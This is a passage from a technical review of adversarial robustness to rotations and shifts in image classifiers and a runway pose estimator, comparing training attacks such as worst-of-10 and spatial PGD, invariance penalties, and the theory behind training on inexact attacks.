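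GeoRobust would not save compute as a training attack. In the experiment with rotations and shifts, it tested an average of 1,187 versions of each picture, more than the 775 in the grid that Engstrom and colleagues had already rejected for training. It saves time only compared with the much larger grids that a careful test may need.

### Finding a runway from a tilted camera

A later application replaces the classifier with a system that helps an aircraft land. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, use a neural network to find the four corners of a runway in a camera image, and a geometric solver calculates the aircraft's position from them. The attacker tilts the image or changes its contrast, and succeeds if the calculated position is more than 1,000 metres off. Theau and Ducoffe leave shifts out of the experiments because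 a shift can make the network switch abruptly from one detected object to another, which violates the Lipschitz assumption.

On 100 images, Theau and Ducoffe compared GeoRobust with random search and APGD, the automated form of PGD used in AutoAttack. APGD did no better than random search with rotation alone, and did worse when contrast changes were added. For rotations up to 10° combined with moderate changes in contrast, the median position error under APGD levelled off at around 500 metres, while under GeoRobust it passed 1,000 metres within two seconds.

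Theau and Ducoffe again blame the many local maxima, but APGD had a further handicap. The usual solver provides no gradients, so they replaced it with a differentiable one for this attack. On 1,000 images, using the corners the network had detected, the two solvers had similar median errors, 5.9% and 6.8% of the distance. But the differentiable solver's mean error was 58.6%, because it went badly wrong on some images. The attack searches for large errors, so its gradients may have been least reliable where they mattered most. Theau and Ducoffe also assign an error of 5,000 metres whenever the network fails to find the runway. That penalty is constant and has no slope leading up to it, so a gradient attack can reach it only by accident, while GeoRobust can find it by testing a point.

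Theau and Ducoffe also report that GeoRobust reduced the remaining search area by more than 80% within ten rounds, and they call the discarded regions mathematically safe. The method doesn't support a claim that strong, because the remaining area contains only the boxes GeoRobust has currently selected for division, and the search can return to any of the others in a later round.

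## How well models trained on weak attacks resist the full search

Worst-of-10 misses many of the errors that a grid search finds, and five-step spatial PGD misses most of them. Yet training against either attack makes models far more robust to a grid search than ordinary training does. On CIFAR-10, training against either one raises accuracy under the grid search from below 10% to about 70%.

### Picking the worst of ten

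In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, training on the worst of ten random transformations of each picture, instead of a single random one, raised accuracy against the full grid search from 58.90% to 69.17% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.90% to 52.76% on ImageNet. On MNIST, training on a single random transformation already gave 95.79%, and worst-of-10 added 1.5 percentage points.

On ImageNet, training on random transformations raised accuracy under the grid search by only 1.5 points over the standard model and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by ten points. Worst-of-10 training raised grid accuracy by 21 points and left accuracy on unaltered photographs at 76.14%, about the same as standard training. Yang and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect on unaltered pictures in CIFAR-10, where random transformations lowered accuracy from 92.11% to 89.93% and worst-of-10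 training lowered it only to 91.76%. Neither group explains why training on harder pictures reduces accuracy on unaltered ones less.

Training on a wider range of rotations and shifts than the attacker may use gave mixed results. When Engstrom and colleagues trained with worst-of-10 on rotations up to 40° and shifts up to 13% of the image, grid accuracy over the original range rose to 71.15% on CIFAR-10 but fell to 50.23% on ImageNet.

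They conjectured that a more reliable search for the worst transformation would improve on worst-of-10, but they doubted that gradients could provide one. They blamed the difficulties of first-order attacks for the apparently weaker results of an earlier defence by Kanbak and colleagues, which fine-tuned models on such an attack.

### Voting when the model is used

A defender can also use compute after training. The CIFAR-10 model trained on the wider range classifies 92.11% of pictures correctly after one random transformation, but only 71.15% after the worst one on the grid. Engstrom and colleagues exploit this difference by making several randomly transformed copies of each incoming picture, classifying each copy, and returning the most common answer. The transformations are small, at most 15° and 5% of the image size. If the attacker has found a narrow band of harmful angles, many of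 the copies will fall outside it.

Voting raised that model's grid accuracy to 81.52% and its accuracy on unaltered images from 91.00% to 93.40%. On ImageNet, voting raised grid accuracy by less, from 52.76% to 56.45%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about one percentage point.

Voting works well only if the model already copes with most transformations. For a standard CIFAR-10 model, it raised grid accuracy only from 2.82% to 7.85% and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 92.62% to 80.37%. On MNIST, it lowered the standard model's grid accuracy from 26.02% to 18.80%. If the attacker has already rotated a digit by 30°, voting can rotate it as far as 45°, which a standard model isn't trained to handle. This may also be why voting helped the CIFAR-10 models trained on the wider range more than the others.

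Voting can partly replace a stronger training attack. A CIFAR-10 model trained on single random transformations from the wider range reached 76.54% with voting, more than worst-of-10 training achieved without it. Ten votes add nine forward passes to each prediction, the same number that worst-of-10 adds for each image processed in training. For a training run as long as Yang and colleagues use, voting therefore uses less total compute until the model has made about 5.12 million predictions. Voting fails as a substitute on ImageNet, where it brought the randomly trained models to 46.98% at best.

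### Penalising inconsistent outputs

Yang and colleagues compared worst-of-10 and spatial PGD, with and without an invariance regulariser. They trained ResNet-32, a fairly small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and ran a few configurations on CIFAR-100. Every method used the same number of training steps on a given dataset, and the results are averages over five runs.

With a regulariser, the defender minimises

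$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\tilde{x},y) + \lambda\,R(\theta,x,y)\big],$$

where $R$ is the penalty, $\lambda$ sets its weight, and $\tilde{x}$ is the picture on which the model has to get the label right. That can be the original $x$ or the transformed version $x'$ that the training attack returns. (A third option, a "mixed" batch, uses both.)

The two main penalties differ in how they measure disagreement. Let $f(x)$ be the model's logits, the raw scores it gives each class, and let $p(x)$ be the probabilities that the softmax function computes from them. Logit pairing takes the squared distance between the scores, and the KL penalty takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities:

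$$R_{\text{LP}} = \|f(x')-f(x)\|_2^2, \qquad R_{\text{KL}} = \sum_j p_j(x')\,\ln\frac{p_j(x')}{p_j(x)}.$$

Suppose there are two classes, and the model gives the original picture scores of 2.2 and 0, so the correct class has a probability of 90%. After a rotation, the scores are 0.4 and 0, and the probability falls to 60%. The logit pairing penalty is then $1.8^2 = 3.24$, and the KL penalty is about 0.31. Both penalize the drop in confidence even though the model classified both pictures correctly.

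With logit pairing, the training attack still searches for the transformation with the highest classification loss. With the KL penalty, it instead searches for the transformation with the largest divergence, so it doesn't need the label. Yang and colleagues justify such penalties by proving that, under certain conditions, the model with the lowest robust loss gives the same output throughout each transformation set.

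The table shows CIFAR-10 grid accuracy in percent. Compute is relative to ordinary training, by the earlier count of passes with $b=1$.

| Training attack | No penalty | Logit pairing | KL penalty | Compute without penalty | Compute with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random version | 58.29 | 71.49 | 73.50 | 1 | 2 |
| Worst-of-10 | 71.17 | 75.90 | 77.34 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Worst-of-20 | not reported | 76.78 | 77.52 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
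| Spatial PGD, 5 steps | 69.74 | 77.80 | 78.89 | 6 | 7 |

In the columns for no penalty and logit pairing, the model learns the label from the transformed picture. In the KL column, it learns the label only from the original picture, and the transformed picture affects the weights only through the penalty.

### Spatial PGD as a training attack

Without a penalty, training on spatial PGD gives slightly lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 than training on worst-of-10, at 69.74% against 71.17%, or about 5% more errors. The difference may be smaller, because Yang and colleagues report 70.35% for the same worst-of-10 method in their comparison of the two grids. They trained the unpenalised models with two batch sizes and kept the better result, which might explain why the two worst-of-10 figures differ. On CIFAR-100 the attacks are nearly level, at 37.87% for spatial PGD and 38.21% for worst-of-10.

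On SVHN, a model trained with spatial PGD has 87.29% grid accuracy, compared with 90.35% for worst-of-10, so the spatial PGD model makes about a third more errors. On CIFAR-10, the gap widens to almost four points when the model trains on a mixed batch, with 64.26% for spatial PGD and 68.14% for worst-of-10. So a defender who uses no penalty should prefer worst-of-10.

With logit pairing, the order reverses and spatial PGD does best on CIFAR-10, at 77.80% against 75.90% for worst-of-10 and 76.78% for worst-of-20. The standard errors of these averages are 0.31 points or less. The advantage is larger on CIFAR-100, where mixed batches with logit pairing give 52.58% for spatial PGD, 49.30% for worst-of-10 and 49.98% for worst-of-20. On SVHN, the two attacks are too close to rank, at 92.32% and 92.04%.

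Engstrom and colleagues were therefore only partly right about first-order attacks. Spatial PGD is nearly useless for testing these models, but training on it with a penalty produces the most robust models in the study. Its success is also hard to explain given how little its five steps move a picture. Even without a penalty, refining a random starting point with these steps gains more than 11 points over the random transformation alone.

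Their other conjecture, that a better search would help, has only weak support. Going from one random version to ten adds about four points with a penalty. Going from ten to twenty adds 0.9 with logit pairing and 0.2 with the KL penalty, and the second figure is within the noise. Nobody in these studies trained on the full grid, so we can only guess its effect. If every further doubling added another 0.9 points, 775 random draws would bring logit pairing to a little over 81%. The true figure is probably lower, because the returns are already shrinking.

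### The penalty changes more than the attack does

Adding the KL penalty to training on single random transformations raises CIFAR-10 grid accuracy from 58.29% to 73.50%. This is higher than worst-of-10 training reaches without a penalty, and it takes little more than a third of the compute. On SVHN the two methods are about equal, at 90.69% and 90.35%.

Without the KL penalty, the choice of attack matters a good deal, since one random version and worst-of-10 differ by 13 points. With the penalty, the full range from the weakest attack to the best is 5.4 points. The penalty also adds 6 points to worst-of-10 and 9 to spatial PGD. For most budgets, then, extra compute should go to the second forward and backward pass that the penalty needs before it goes to a stronger search.

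Grid search uses only the model's outputs, so gradient masking can't explain the penalised models' scores. These models also lose less when the grid gets finer. Of the three CIFAR-10 models tested on the finer grid, the one with logit pairing lost 1.3 points and the two without it lost 2.1 and 2.5. Yang and colleagues plotted the harmful angles for 100 random pictures and found that these angles were more fragmented for a model trained on mixed batches without a penalty than for the same model with logit pairing. A grid is less likely to miss errors that fall in fewer, wider bands of angles.

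The penalised models in the table are less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, scoring between 88.75% and 90.83%, against 92.11% for standard training. On unaltered SVHN pictures, spatial PGD plus the KL penalty is more accurate than standard training, at 96.54% against 95.48%. SVHN's house numbers are photographed at many angles, so a model that handles tilt well also does better on the ordinary test set.

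The choice of penalty is less clear. Yang and colleagues generally favour KL, and suggest that it works better because it is an upper bound on the squared distance and so restricts the model more. But that bound holds for distances between probabilities, and their distance penalties act on the logits, which can be much further apart, as in the example above. Wang (2022) favours the squared distance in a separate comparison of such penalties on image classification benchmarks.

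### How far to trust these numbers

The main weakness is that Yang and colleagues chose the $\lambda$ with the highest grid accuracy on the same test pictures they used to report the result. The unpenalised methods have no $\lambda$ to tune, although the choice between batch sizes gave them a smaller advantage of the same kind. With 10,000 test pictures the bias is probably well under a point or two, and grid accuracy stayed above that of the unpenalised methods over a wide range of $\lambda$. The bias can't explain a gain of 15 points, but it could easily produce a difference as small as the one between worst-of-10 and worst-of-20.

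The preprint also contains what look like copying errors. For CIFAR-100, it lists spatial PGD with logit pairing at 89.82% on unaltered pictures and 78.89% under the grid. These figures and their standard errors are identical to those for spatial PGD with the KL penalty on CIFAR-10, and no other CIFAR-100 model in the tables exceeds 74% on unaltered pictures. The 52.58% given above comes from the neighbouring mixed-batch entry, which is consistent with the other results. The figure for single random transformations with logit pairing on CIFAR-10 also seems to be miscopied in one table, which gives 73.22%, the result for a KL model. Another table gives the more plausible 71.49%.

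The version that Yang and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2019 changes several of the preprint's CIFAR-10 averages by up to 0.9 points. Worst-of-10 without a penalty averages 70.97%, and random transformations with the KL penalty average 73.32%. With logit pairing, spatial PGD averages 77.68% and worst-of-10 averages 75.67%. These comparisons come out the same way as in the preprint, but the ranking of the penalties changes. For worst-of-10 with the label learned from the transformed picture, the KL penalty was ahead of a squared-distance penalty in the preprint, 77.47% to 77.06%, but is behind in the published version, 76.61% to 77.06%.

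The networks and images are also small. A conference reviewer asked Yang and colleagues why they had not used larger datasets such as ImageNet, and worried that results on SVHN and CIFAR-10 might be biased. In the published version, they use a larger network, ResNet-50, for CIFAR-100 and report relative gains from the penalties similar to those on the other two datasets. But worst-of-10 had its largest advantage over random transformations on ImageNet, so ImageNet would have been the most informative dataset for testing whether a penalty can make up for a weak attack.

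### Networks with invariance built in

A designer can try to make a model ignore rotations through its architecture instead of its training. Yang and colleagues tested three such designs. G-ResNet44 applies each filter in four orientations a quarter turn apart, and in mirror image, so that its internal features rotate with the picture. Spatial transformer networks and equivariant transformer networks estimate how the picture has been transformed and try to undo the transformation before classifying.

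None of these architectures was enough on its own to withstand a grid search. G-ResNet44 scored 16.85% on CIFAR-10, against 9.52% for an ordinary ResNet-32. On SVHN, the spatial transformer scored 36.68%, but the equivariant transformer scored 13.15%, worse than the ordinary network's 18.85%. G-ResNet44 probably did poorly because it is built to be symmetric under quarter turns, which lie far outside the attacker's range of 30° either way, and that symmetry does little to protect it against a turn of 10°.

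Training with random rotations raised G-ResNet44's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 71.64%, 13 points above an ordinary network trained with random transformations. This gain from the architecture was nearly as large as the gain from the KL penalty, and G-ResNet44 was more accurate on unaltered pictures (93.08%) than any penalised model. The ordinary network with random transformations and the KL penalty was still slightly more robust. On SVHN, the specialised networks reached between 79.28% and 84.9% with random rotations, while the ordinary network with the KL penalty reached 90.69%.

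Yang and colleagues never trained a specialised network on worst-of-10, spatial PGD or a penalty, and they leave that combination to future work, so this isn't quite a comparison between architecture and training. They also couldn't get either kind of transformer network above 86% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, so they report no CIFAR-10 results for them.

Yang and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the angle and shifts applied to a picture, and placed it in front of a classifier trained on random transformations. When the system had to turn back the transformed picture itself, losing more of the image to black borders, its best grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44.88%, well below what plain random transformations achieve. The combination reached 84.31%, apparently the highest of any variant, when the predicted transformation was subtracted from the attacker's and only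 the remainder was applied to the original picture. That method can't be used as a defence, because a real defender has neither the original picture nor the attacker's parameters. The higher figure shows how much robustness a good estimate of the angle could add if turning the picture back did no damage.

### Stronger searches on handwritten digits

Barbany Mayor reports one of the few cases in which a defender used much more compute for the search than worst-of-10 does. With ten candidates, his stored search had slightly lower grid accuracy on MNIST than worst-of-10. With twenty it matched worst-of-10 at 87.05%, and with fifty it reached 90.08%, though training took roughly five times as long as with ten.

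Using fifty candidates thus removed almost a quarter of the errors that remained after worst-of-10 training. That is a better return than worst-of-20 gave on CIFAR-10, though Barbany Mayor used no penalty, which left more room for the attack to help. He also didn't train on worst-of-50, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gain comes from the stored search and how much from trying more transformations.

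The gain from training on fifty candidates instead of ten appeared only under the grid search. Under a worst-of-10 evaluation attack, the model trained on fifty candidates scored 96.76% and the model trained on worst-of-10 scored 96.81%.

His absolute numbers don't transfer to other studies. With the same range of rotations and shifts, his standard digit classifier had a grid accuracy of zero, while Engstrom and colleagues' classifier had 26.02%. Worst-of-10 training gave 87.16% in his experiments and 97.32% in theirs. The networks differed, and the length of training probably did too. His data augmentation also gave zero, but he used only mirror flips, applied once before training began, so this result doesn't show how well random rotations would work.

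Worst-of-10 training still helped a great deal when slant and scaling were added. The model kept 40% accuracy against 100 random draws, compared with zero for standard training, and accuracy on unaltered digits fell only from 98.91% to 97.05%.

Barbany Mayor got much worse results with CMA-ES, a more elaborate random search that used twelve forward passes per picture. CMA-ES learns which parameters tend to cause errors together and concentrates its draws accordingly. The models trained on it classified 9.80% of unaltered digits correctly, which is no better than guessing. He blames the search's covariance matrix, its estimate of the links between parameters, which never stabilized.

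The method as he describes it also contains a mistake that could make this worse. To stop the search from shrinking to a point, he tried to hold the determinant of the covariance matrix at 1 by dividing the matrix by its determinant $D$. For a matrix with six rows, this changes the determinant to $D^{-5}$. A determinant of 0.5 becomes 32, and a second correction would make it about $3\times10^{-8}$, so the spread of the draws would swing widely. Without the correction, the models did better on unaltered digits, at 31.87% and 34.48%, but had almost no accuracy against ten random draws.

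## When an imperfect attack still gives a useful training signal

Training on spatial PGD makes CIFAR-10 models far more robust than ordinary training does, although the attack finds only about a tenth of the errors that a grid search finds in the same models. The standard mathematical argument for adversarial training doesn't explain this, because it assumes the attack finds the worst version of every picture.

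### Danskin's theorem

For one picture $x$ with label $y$, let $\varphi(\theta) = \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta,x',y)$ be the worst-case loss. To reduce it, the defender needs its gradient with respect to the weights $\theta$. Changing the weights can also change which version of the picture is worst, but Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, shows when the defender can ignore this effect in computing the gradient.

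Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, a research talk, sets out the conditions. The set of allowed versions must be compact, which for rotations means that the range is bounded and includes its end points. The loss must be continuous, and for every version its gradient with respect to the weights must exist and vary continuously. The slope of $\varphi$ in a direction $v$ is then

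$$D_v\varphi(\theta) = \max_{x^* \in S^*(\theta)} \big\langle v, \nabla_\theta L(\theta,x^*,y)\big\rangle,$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ contains every version that ties for the highest loss. If there is only one such version, the formula reduces to $\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,x^*,y)$. The defender can find the worst version, treat it as a fixed training picture, and differentiate as usual.

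Real networks meet these conditions only roughly. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and so have a kink at zero, where no gradient exists. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem that allows such kinks, but it still requires at least one exact maximiser. Using a point that is not a maximiser can give a gradient of zero, which stops training.

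Mądry and colleagues argued that the theorem remains useful when PGD returns only a local maximum, because one can shrink the allowed set to a region where that maximum is the highest point and apply the theorem there. If the input fools the model, a training step lowers the loss on that input, but the same step can raise the loss on other allowed inputs. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to an inexact attack, and relies instead on the observation that training on PGD seems to work, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

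### One weight and two transformations

In a made-up example, a model has a single weight $w$, and a picture has two allowed transformations, with losses $(w-1)^2$ and $(w+1)^2$. At $w=0.2$ the losses are 0.64 and 1.44, so the second transformation is the worse one. The gradient of its loss is 2.4. Training moves the weight against the gradient, so $w$ falls towards zero, where the worst-case loss has its minimum of 1.

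An attack that returns the first transformation gives a gradient of $-1.6$ instead, and $w$ rises. If the attack makes this mistake at every step, $w$ ends up at 1. The loss on the attacked inputs is then zero, while the true worst-case loss is 4.

Now suppose the attack is random and finds the worst transformation with probability $q$. At $w=0.2$ the average gradient is

$$2.4q - 1.6(1-q) = 4q - 1.6,$$

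which is positive when $q$ is above 40%. The attack can miss the worst case more often than it finds it and still push the weight the right way on average.

Missing the worst case would do no harm at this point if both gradients had the same sign. For example, if the first transformation's loss were $(w+0.5)^2$, its gradient at $w=0.2$ would be 1.4, and training on either transformation would lower both losses.

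An attack that falls only slightly short of the maximum loss can reverse the gradient's direction. März (2023), in *Robust Optimization for Adversarial Deep Learning*, uses the loss $\big((w-u)^2+\tau u\big)/2$, where the attacker chooses $u$ between $-1$ and 1 and $\tau$ is small and positive. At $w=0$, the strongest attack is $u=1$. The loss at $u=-1$ is lower by only $\tau$, but the gradient with respect to $w$ is $+1$ instead of $-1$, however small $\tau$ is.

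This is less alarming than it looks, because the worst-case loss in März's example is lowest at $w=\tau/2$, so the weight is already almost as good as it can be. The same holds more generally if the loss is convex in the weights. Suppose the attack returns a version $\tilde x$ whose loss is within $\tau$ of the maximum. Let $g$ be the gradient at $\tilde x$, and let $\theta^*$ be the best weights. Convexity gives

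$$\varphi(\theta^*) \ge L(\theta^*,\tilde x,y) \ge L(\theta,\tilde x,y) + g\cdot(\theta^*-\theta) \ge \varphi(\theta) - \tau + g\cdot(\theta^*-\theta),$$

and therefore

$$g\cdot(\theta-\theta^*) \ge \varphi(\theta)-\varphi(\theta^*)-\tau.$$

As long as the worst-case loss is more than $\tau$ above its minimum, the right-hand side is positive, and a small enough step against $g$ brings the weights closer to $\theta^*$. So a slightly inexact attack does limited damage to training. But neural networks aren't convex in their weights, so this is a rule of thumb at best. It also can't explain spatial PGD, whose shortfall $\tau$ is presumably large wherever it misses an error that the grid finds.

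### When several versions tie

Even with an exact attack, a training step can raise the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that the gradient at any worst-case input, if it isn't zero, gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk, Dadi et al., 2023) shows that this corollary is false. Cevher, a co-author, gives a counterexample in his talk. The loss is $w\delta$, with $\delta$ between $-1$ and 1, so the worst-case loss is $|w|$. At $w=0$, every $\delta$ is a worst case. If the attack returns $\delta=1$, the gradient in $w$ is 1, and a step against it raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

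No direction would help at $w=0$, because it is already the minimum, but the problem also arises away from a minimum. Suppose a model has two weights, and two versions tie with loss gradients $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$. A small step $-\eta(1,2)$, against the first gradient, lowers the first loss by $5\eta$ and raises the second by $3\eta$. The step $\eta(-1,0)$ would lower both by $\eta$.

Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which finds such a step. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it as searching for the best weighted combination of the gradients from several adversarial examples. In the case above, equal weights give $(1,0)$, and the defender steps in the opposite direction. DDi needs a separate gradient for each example, so computing gradients for all ten versions in worst-of-10 would raise the relative compute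 from 5.5 to 10, by the earlier count with $b=1$.

Exact ties for the highest loss may be rare at the start of training, but minimising the maximum loss tends to create near-ties, since each step lowers the highest loss towards the next highest. For pixel perturbations, Cevher shows that attacks from different random starts end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses.

The experiments are less favourable to DDi than the theory is. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi increased robustness faster than PGD early in training and made training more stable, but only for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (which rescales the values inside a network using statistics from the whole batch). PGD training still works better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and they say current theory can't explain why. The mistake in the corollary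 therefore removes a guarantee, but it doesn't seem to limit the robustness of the networks people normally train.

### Fresh draws against changing weights

Worst-of-10 draws new transformations each time a picture comes up, so a harmful rotation missed in one search may turn up in a later one. In the CIFAR-10 run described earlier, each picture gets about 102 searches, or 1,020 draws, which is more than the 775 points on the grid. If 1% of a picture's transformations fooled the model throughout training, each search would have just under a 10% chance of finding one, and about ten of the 102 searches would succeed.

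The toy case shows how many draws this takes. Suppose nine out of ten transformations have the loss $(w-1)^2$ and the tenth has $(w+1)^2$. With one random transformation per step, $w$ settles around 0.8, where the worst-case loss is 3.24. The worst of $k$ draws includes the tenth transformation with probability $1-0.9^k$. To keep lowering $w$ on average, this probability must exceed 40% at $w=0.2$, which takes five draws, and 50% as $w$ approaches zero, which takes seven. More than seven draws move the weight faster but don't change where it ends up on average. A real network is far more complicated, but a similar effect may explain the small gain from worst-of-10 to worst-of-20.

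Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, put training against a limited attack on a firmer footing. Maximising a function with many peaks is NP-hard in general, so they replace the exact maximum with whatever the attacker's algorithms return. If $A_i(\theta,z_i)$ is the input that algorithm $i$ returns for weights $\theta$ and random seed $z_i$, the defender minimises

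$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{i\le k} L\big(\theta,A_i(\theta,z_i),y\big)\Big].$$

Worst-of-10 fits this description exactly. Each of the ten "algorithms" returns a random transformation that doesn't depend on the weights, so the usual training step follows a correct estimate of the gradient of the average worst-of-10 loss. Training on ten draws is therefore a sound way to minimise this milder objective, even though ten draws approximate the full search poorly.

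Fiez and colleagues prove that, if the loss is smooth enough, stochastic gradient descent reaches a nearly stationary point in a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest slope allowed at that point on a smoothed version of the objective. The smoothed objective falls almost steadily on average, so training can't cycle, as methods for min-max problems sometimes do.

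For a gradient attack, the returned input depends on the weights, and the chain rule adds a second term:

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} + \left(\frac{\partial A}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'}.$$

Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first term of the gradient, which treats the adversarial example $x'$ as fixed, and omits the second, which accounts for how $x'$ changes with the weights. At an exact maximum inside the allowed set, $\partial L/\partial x'$ is zero, so the second term is zero too. If the attack stops early, the second term can matter. For example, with the loss $wu-u^2/2$ at $w=1$, an attack that starts from $u=0$ and takes one gradient step of size 0.5 stops at $u=0.5$, short of the maximum at $u=1$. The first term alone is 0.5, both terms together give 0.75, and the gradient of the true worst-case loss is 1.

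Fiez and colleagues keep both terms, which they say takes at most twice the compute of running the attack and evaluating the loss. They report steady improvement in experiments that include adversarial training. Their proof requires the attack's output to change smoothly with the weights, as it does for several steps of plain gradient ascent. PGD with sign steps doesn't meet this requirement, because its output can jump when a component of the gradient changes sign.

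The second term also carries a risk for the defender. It measures how a change in the weights moves the attack's output, so following it can lower the training loss by leading the attack to a harmless input. This is a form of gradient masking, and the convergence guarantee can hold even when it happens, because the guarantee covers only the loss under the training attack. Worst-of-10 avoids this risk because its draws don't depend on the weights.

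None of this proves that fresh draws are the reason weak attacks train well. The earlier comparison of fresh and fixed variants by Gao and colleagues comes closest to testing this, but it doesn't isolate the effect of freshness. A cleaner test would reuse each picture's first ten draws for the whole run and keep everything else the same.

### Weights shared between transformations

A network uses the same weights for every version of a picture, so training on one rotation may also help with others. In the toy case, this happened when two gradients had the same sign. With many weights, it happens when the angle between the gradients is below 90°. A small step against one gradient then also lowers the other loss, at a rate proportional to the cosine of the angle.

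März measured the angles between weight gradients for pixel perturbations on ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the median angle, in degrees, between the gradient after a sixteen-step attack and the gradient for a weaker attack or an unaltered picture. The attacks used $\varepsilon = 3$ on the 0 to 255 scale.

| How the model was trained | One attack step | Two attack steps | Unaltered picture |
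|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.8 | 68.9 | 84.9 |
| On multi-step PGD | 8.4 | 5.7 | 21.8 |
| On one step from a random start | 5.5 | 3.6 | 20.0 |

The figures for the two robust models don't establish März's conclusion that gradients from weak and strong attacks are similar enough to explain why adversarial training works without the guarantees of Danskin's theorem. Even an unaltered picture gives a gradient within about 22° of the strong attack's, and training on unaltered pictures doesn't make a model robust. Presumably most of each gradient relates to recognising the picture at all, so two gradients can be close and still differ in the part that matters for robustness.

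The standard model gives better evidence. A median angle of 76.8° corresponds to a cosine of 0.23, compared with 0.09 for an unaltered picture. A training step based on the one-step attack would therefore typically lower the loss under the sixteen-step attack too, about a quarter as fast as an equally long step in the best direction. When März doubled $\varepsilon$, the angle grew to 83.1°, so an attack that takes little compute seems to give a less useful training signal when the attacker can make larger changes. These measurements come from finished models rather than successive points in training, and they don't cover rotations, where left and right turns may call for quite different corrections.

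### Pairs of outputs that should match

With an invariance regulariser, the attack only has to find a version of the input that changes the model's output, even if the change doesn't cause an error. Yang and colleagues justify this with a theorem about what the most robust model looks like.

The theorem uses the narrower transformation sets, limited to versions that occur in the data, and assumes that they don't overlap, so that every picture belongs to exactly one. A model is invariant if it gives the same output for every picture in a set. If the models available to the defender include all invariant functions, then:

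- every model that minimises the robust loss is invariant;
- for a penalty that is zero only when the model is invariant, minimising the ordinary loss subject to zero penalty also minimises the robust loss.

The first part holds because, when a model's output varies within a set, the defender can use its output for any one picture throughout the set without increasing the robust loss. For each possible label, the loss on that picture can't exceed the highest loss in the set. The change strictly lowers the robust loss if the set has a single best output and the defender picks that one. With the usual cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithm of one over the probability of the correct class, the best probabilities are unique, but the raw scores aren't, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

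In the second part, the constraint replaces the search for the highest loss. In principle, even random pairs would be enough to enforce it. An average of squared differences can be zero only if almost all the differences are zero. So if a model's average penalty over all random rotations is zero and its output changes continuously with the angle, no rotation can raise its loss. In practice, the defender has limited data and a finite penalty weight $\lambda$, and the theorem doesn't establish how close training will come to invariance.

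Yang and colleagues also prove that robustness to transformations need not reduce ordinary accuracy. They make the extra assumption that, within a set, the label doesn't depend on which version the camera recorded. Then a model that minimises the robust loss also minimises the ordinary loss. The argument doesn't apply to pixel perturbations in general, because a picture can lie within $\varepsilon$ of many others and belongs to no single set. Penalised models gained ordinary accuracy on SVHN, which is consistent with the theorem, but lost some on CIFAR-10, so the theorem's idealised conditions evidently don't always hold.

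This explanation for why weak attacks train well has the most direct experimental support. Adding the KL penalty to single random transformations raised CIFAR-10 grid accuracy by 15 points without any search. But this doesn't explain why spatial PGD trains better than worst-of-20 when both use a penalty. The theorems don't depend on how the attack searches, and Yang and colleagues report the success of spatial PGD without establishing its cause. Replacing spatial PGD's five gradient steps with five random steps of the same size would show whether the gradient contributes anything.

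### Weakening the attack on purpose

Some defenders deliberately avoid the strongest attack they could afford. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measure how far an attack is from converging. For pixel perturbations, with $g$ the gradient at the attacked input $x'$, their criterion is

$$c(x') = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle x'-x,\,g\rangle.$$

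The quantity $c$ measures how much further the loss could rise within the allowed set if the loss were linear from $x'$ onwards. It is zero when no small move would help the attacker. "On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training" reports that well-converged attacks are unnecessary early in training and can even harm it, but help later. Its method therefore allows a large $c$ at first and lowers the limit as training proceeds.

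The criterion measures an attack's convergence rather than its strength. Spatial PGD's main weakness is that it gets stuck at low local maxima of the loss over rotations. The criterion wouldn't detect this, because an attack stuck at one of these maxima would also score zero.

März recommends the opposite schedule, with more attack steps early and fewer later, because the gradients of weak and strong attacks differ most on models that aren't yet robust. He didn't test this schedule, and the angles between the gradients show that the strong attack gives a different direction early on, but not that this direction is better for training. The schedule of Wang, Ma and colleagues therefore has stronger support.

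Friendly adversarial training, from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), adjusts the attack for each picture. It aims for the lowest-loss version of the picture that the model still misclassifies by some margin. In practice, it stops PGD at the first error or a few steps later. This saves steps on pictures that are easy to attack and keeps the model from training on inputs far over the boundary between two classes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report better accuracy on unaltered pictures with competitive robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report a similar finding in *Robust Alignment*, that varying the size of the perturbation for training pictures near a decision boundary has minimal effect on robustness.

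### Highest loss or largest margin

A model can classify the version of a picture with the highest loss correctly and still get a version with a lower loss wrong. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives the correct class a probability of 40% on one version and the other two 30% each. On another version, it gives the correct class 45% and one wrong class 50%. The cross-entropy losses are 0.92 and 0.80. An attack that maximises the loss returns the first version, which the model classifies correctly, and misses the error on the second.

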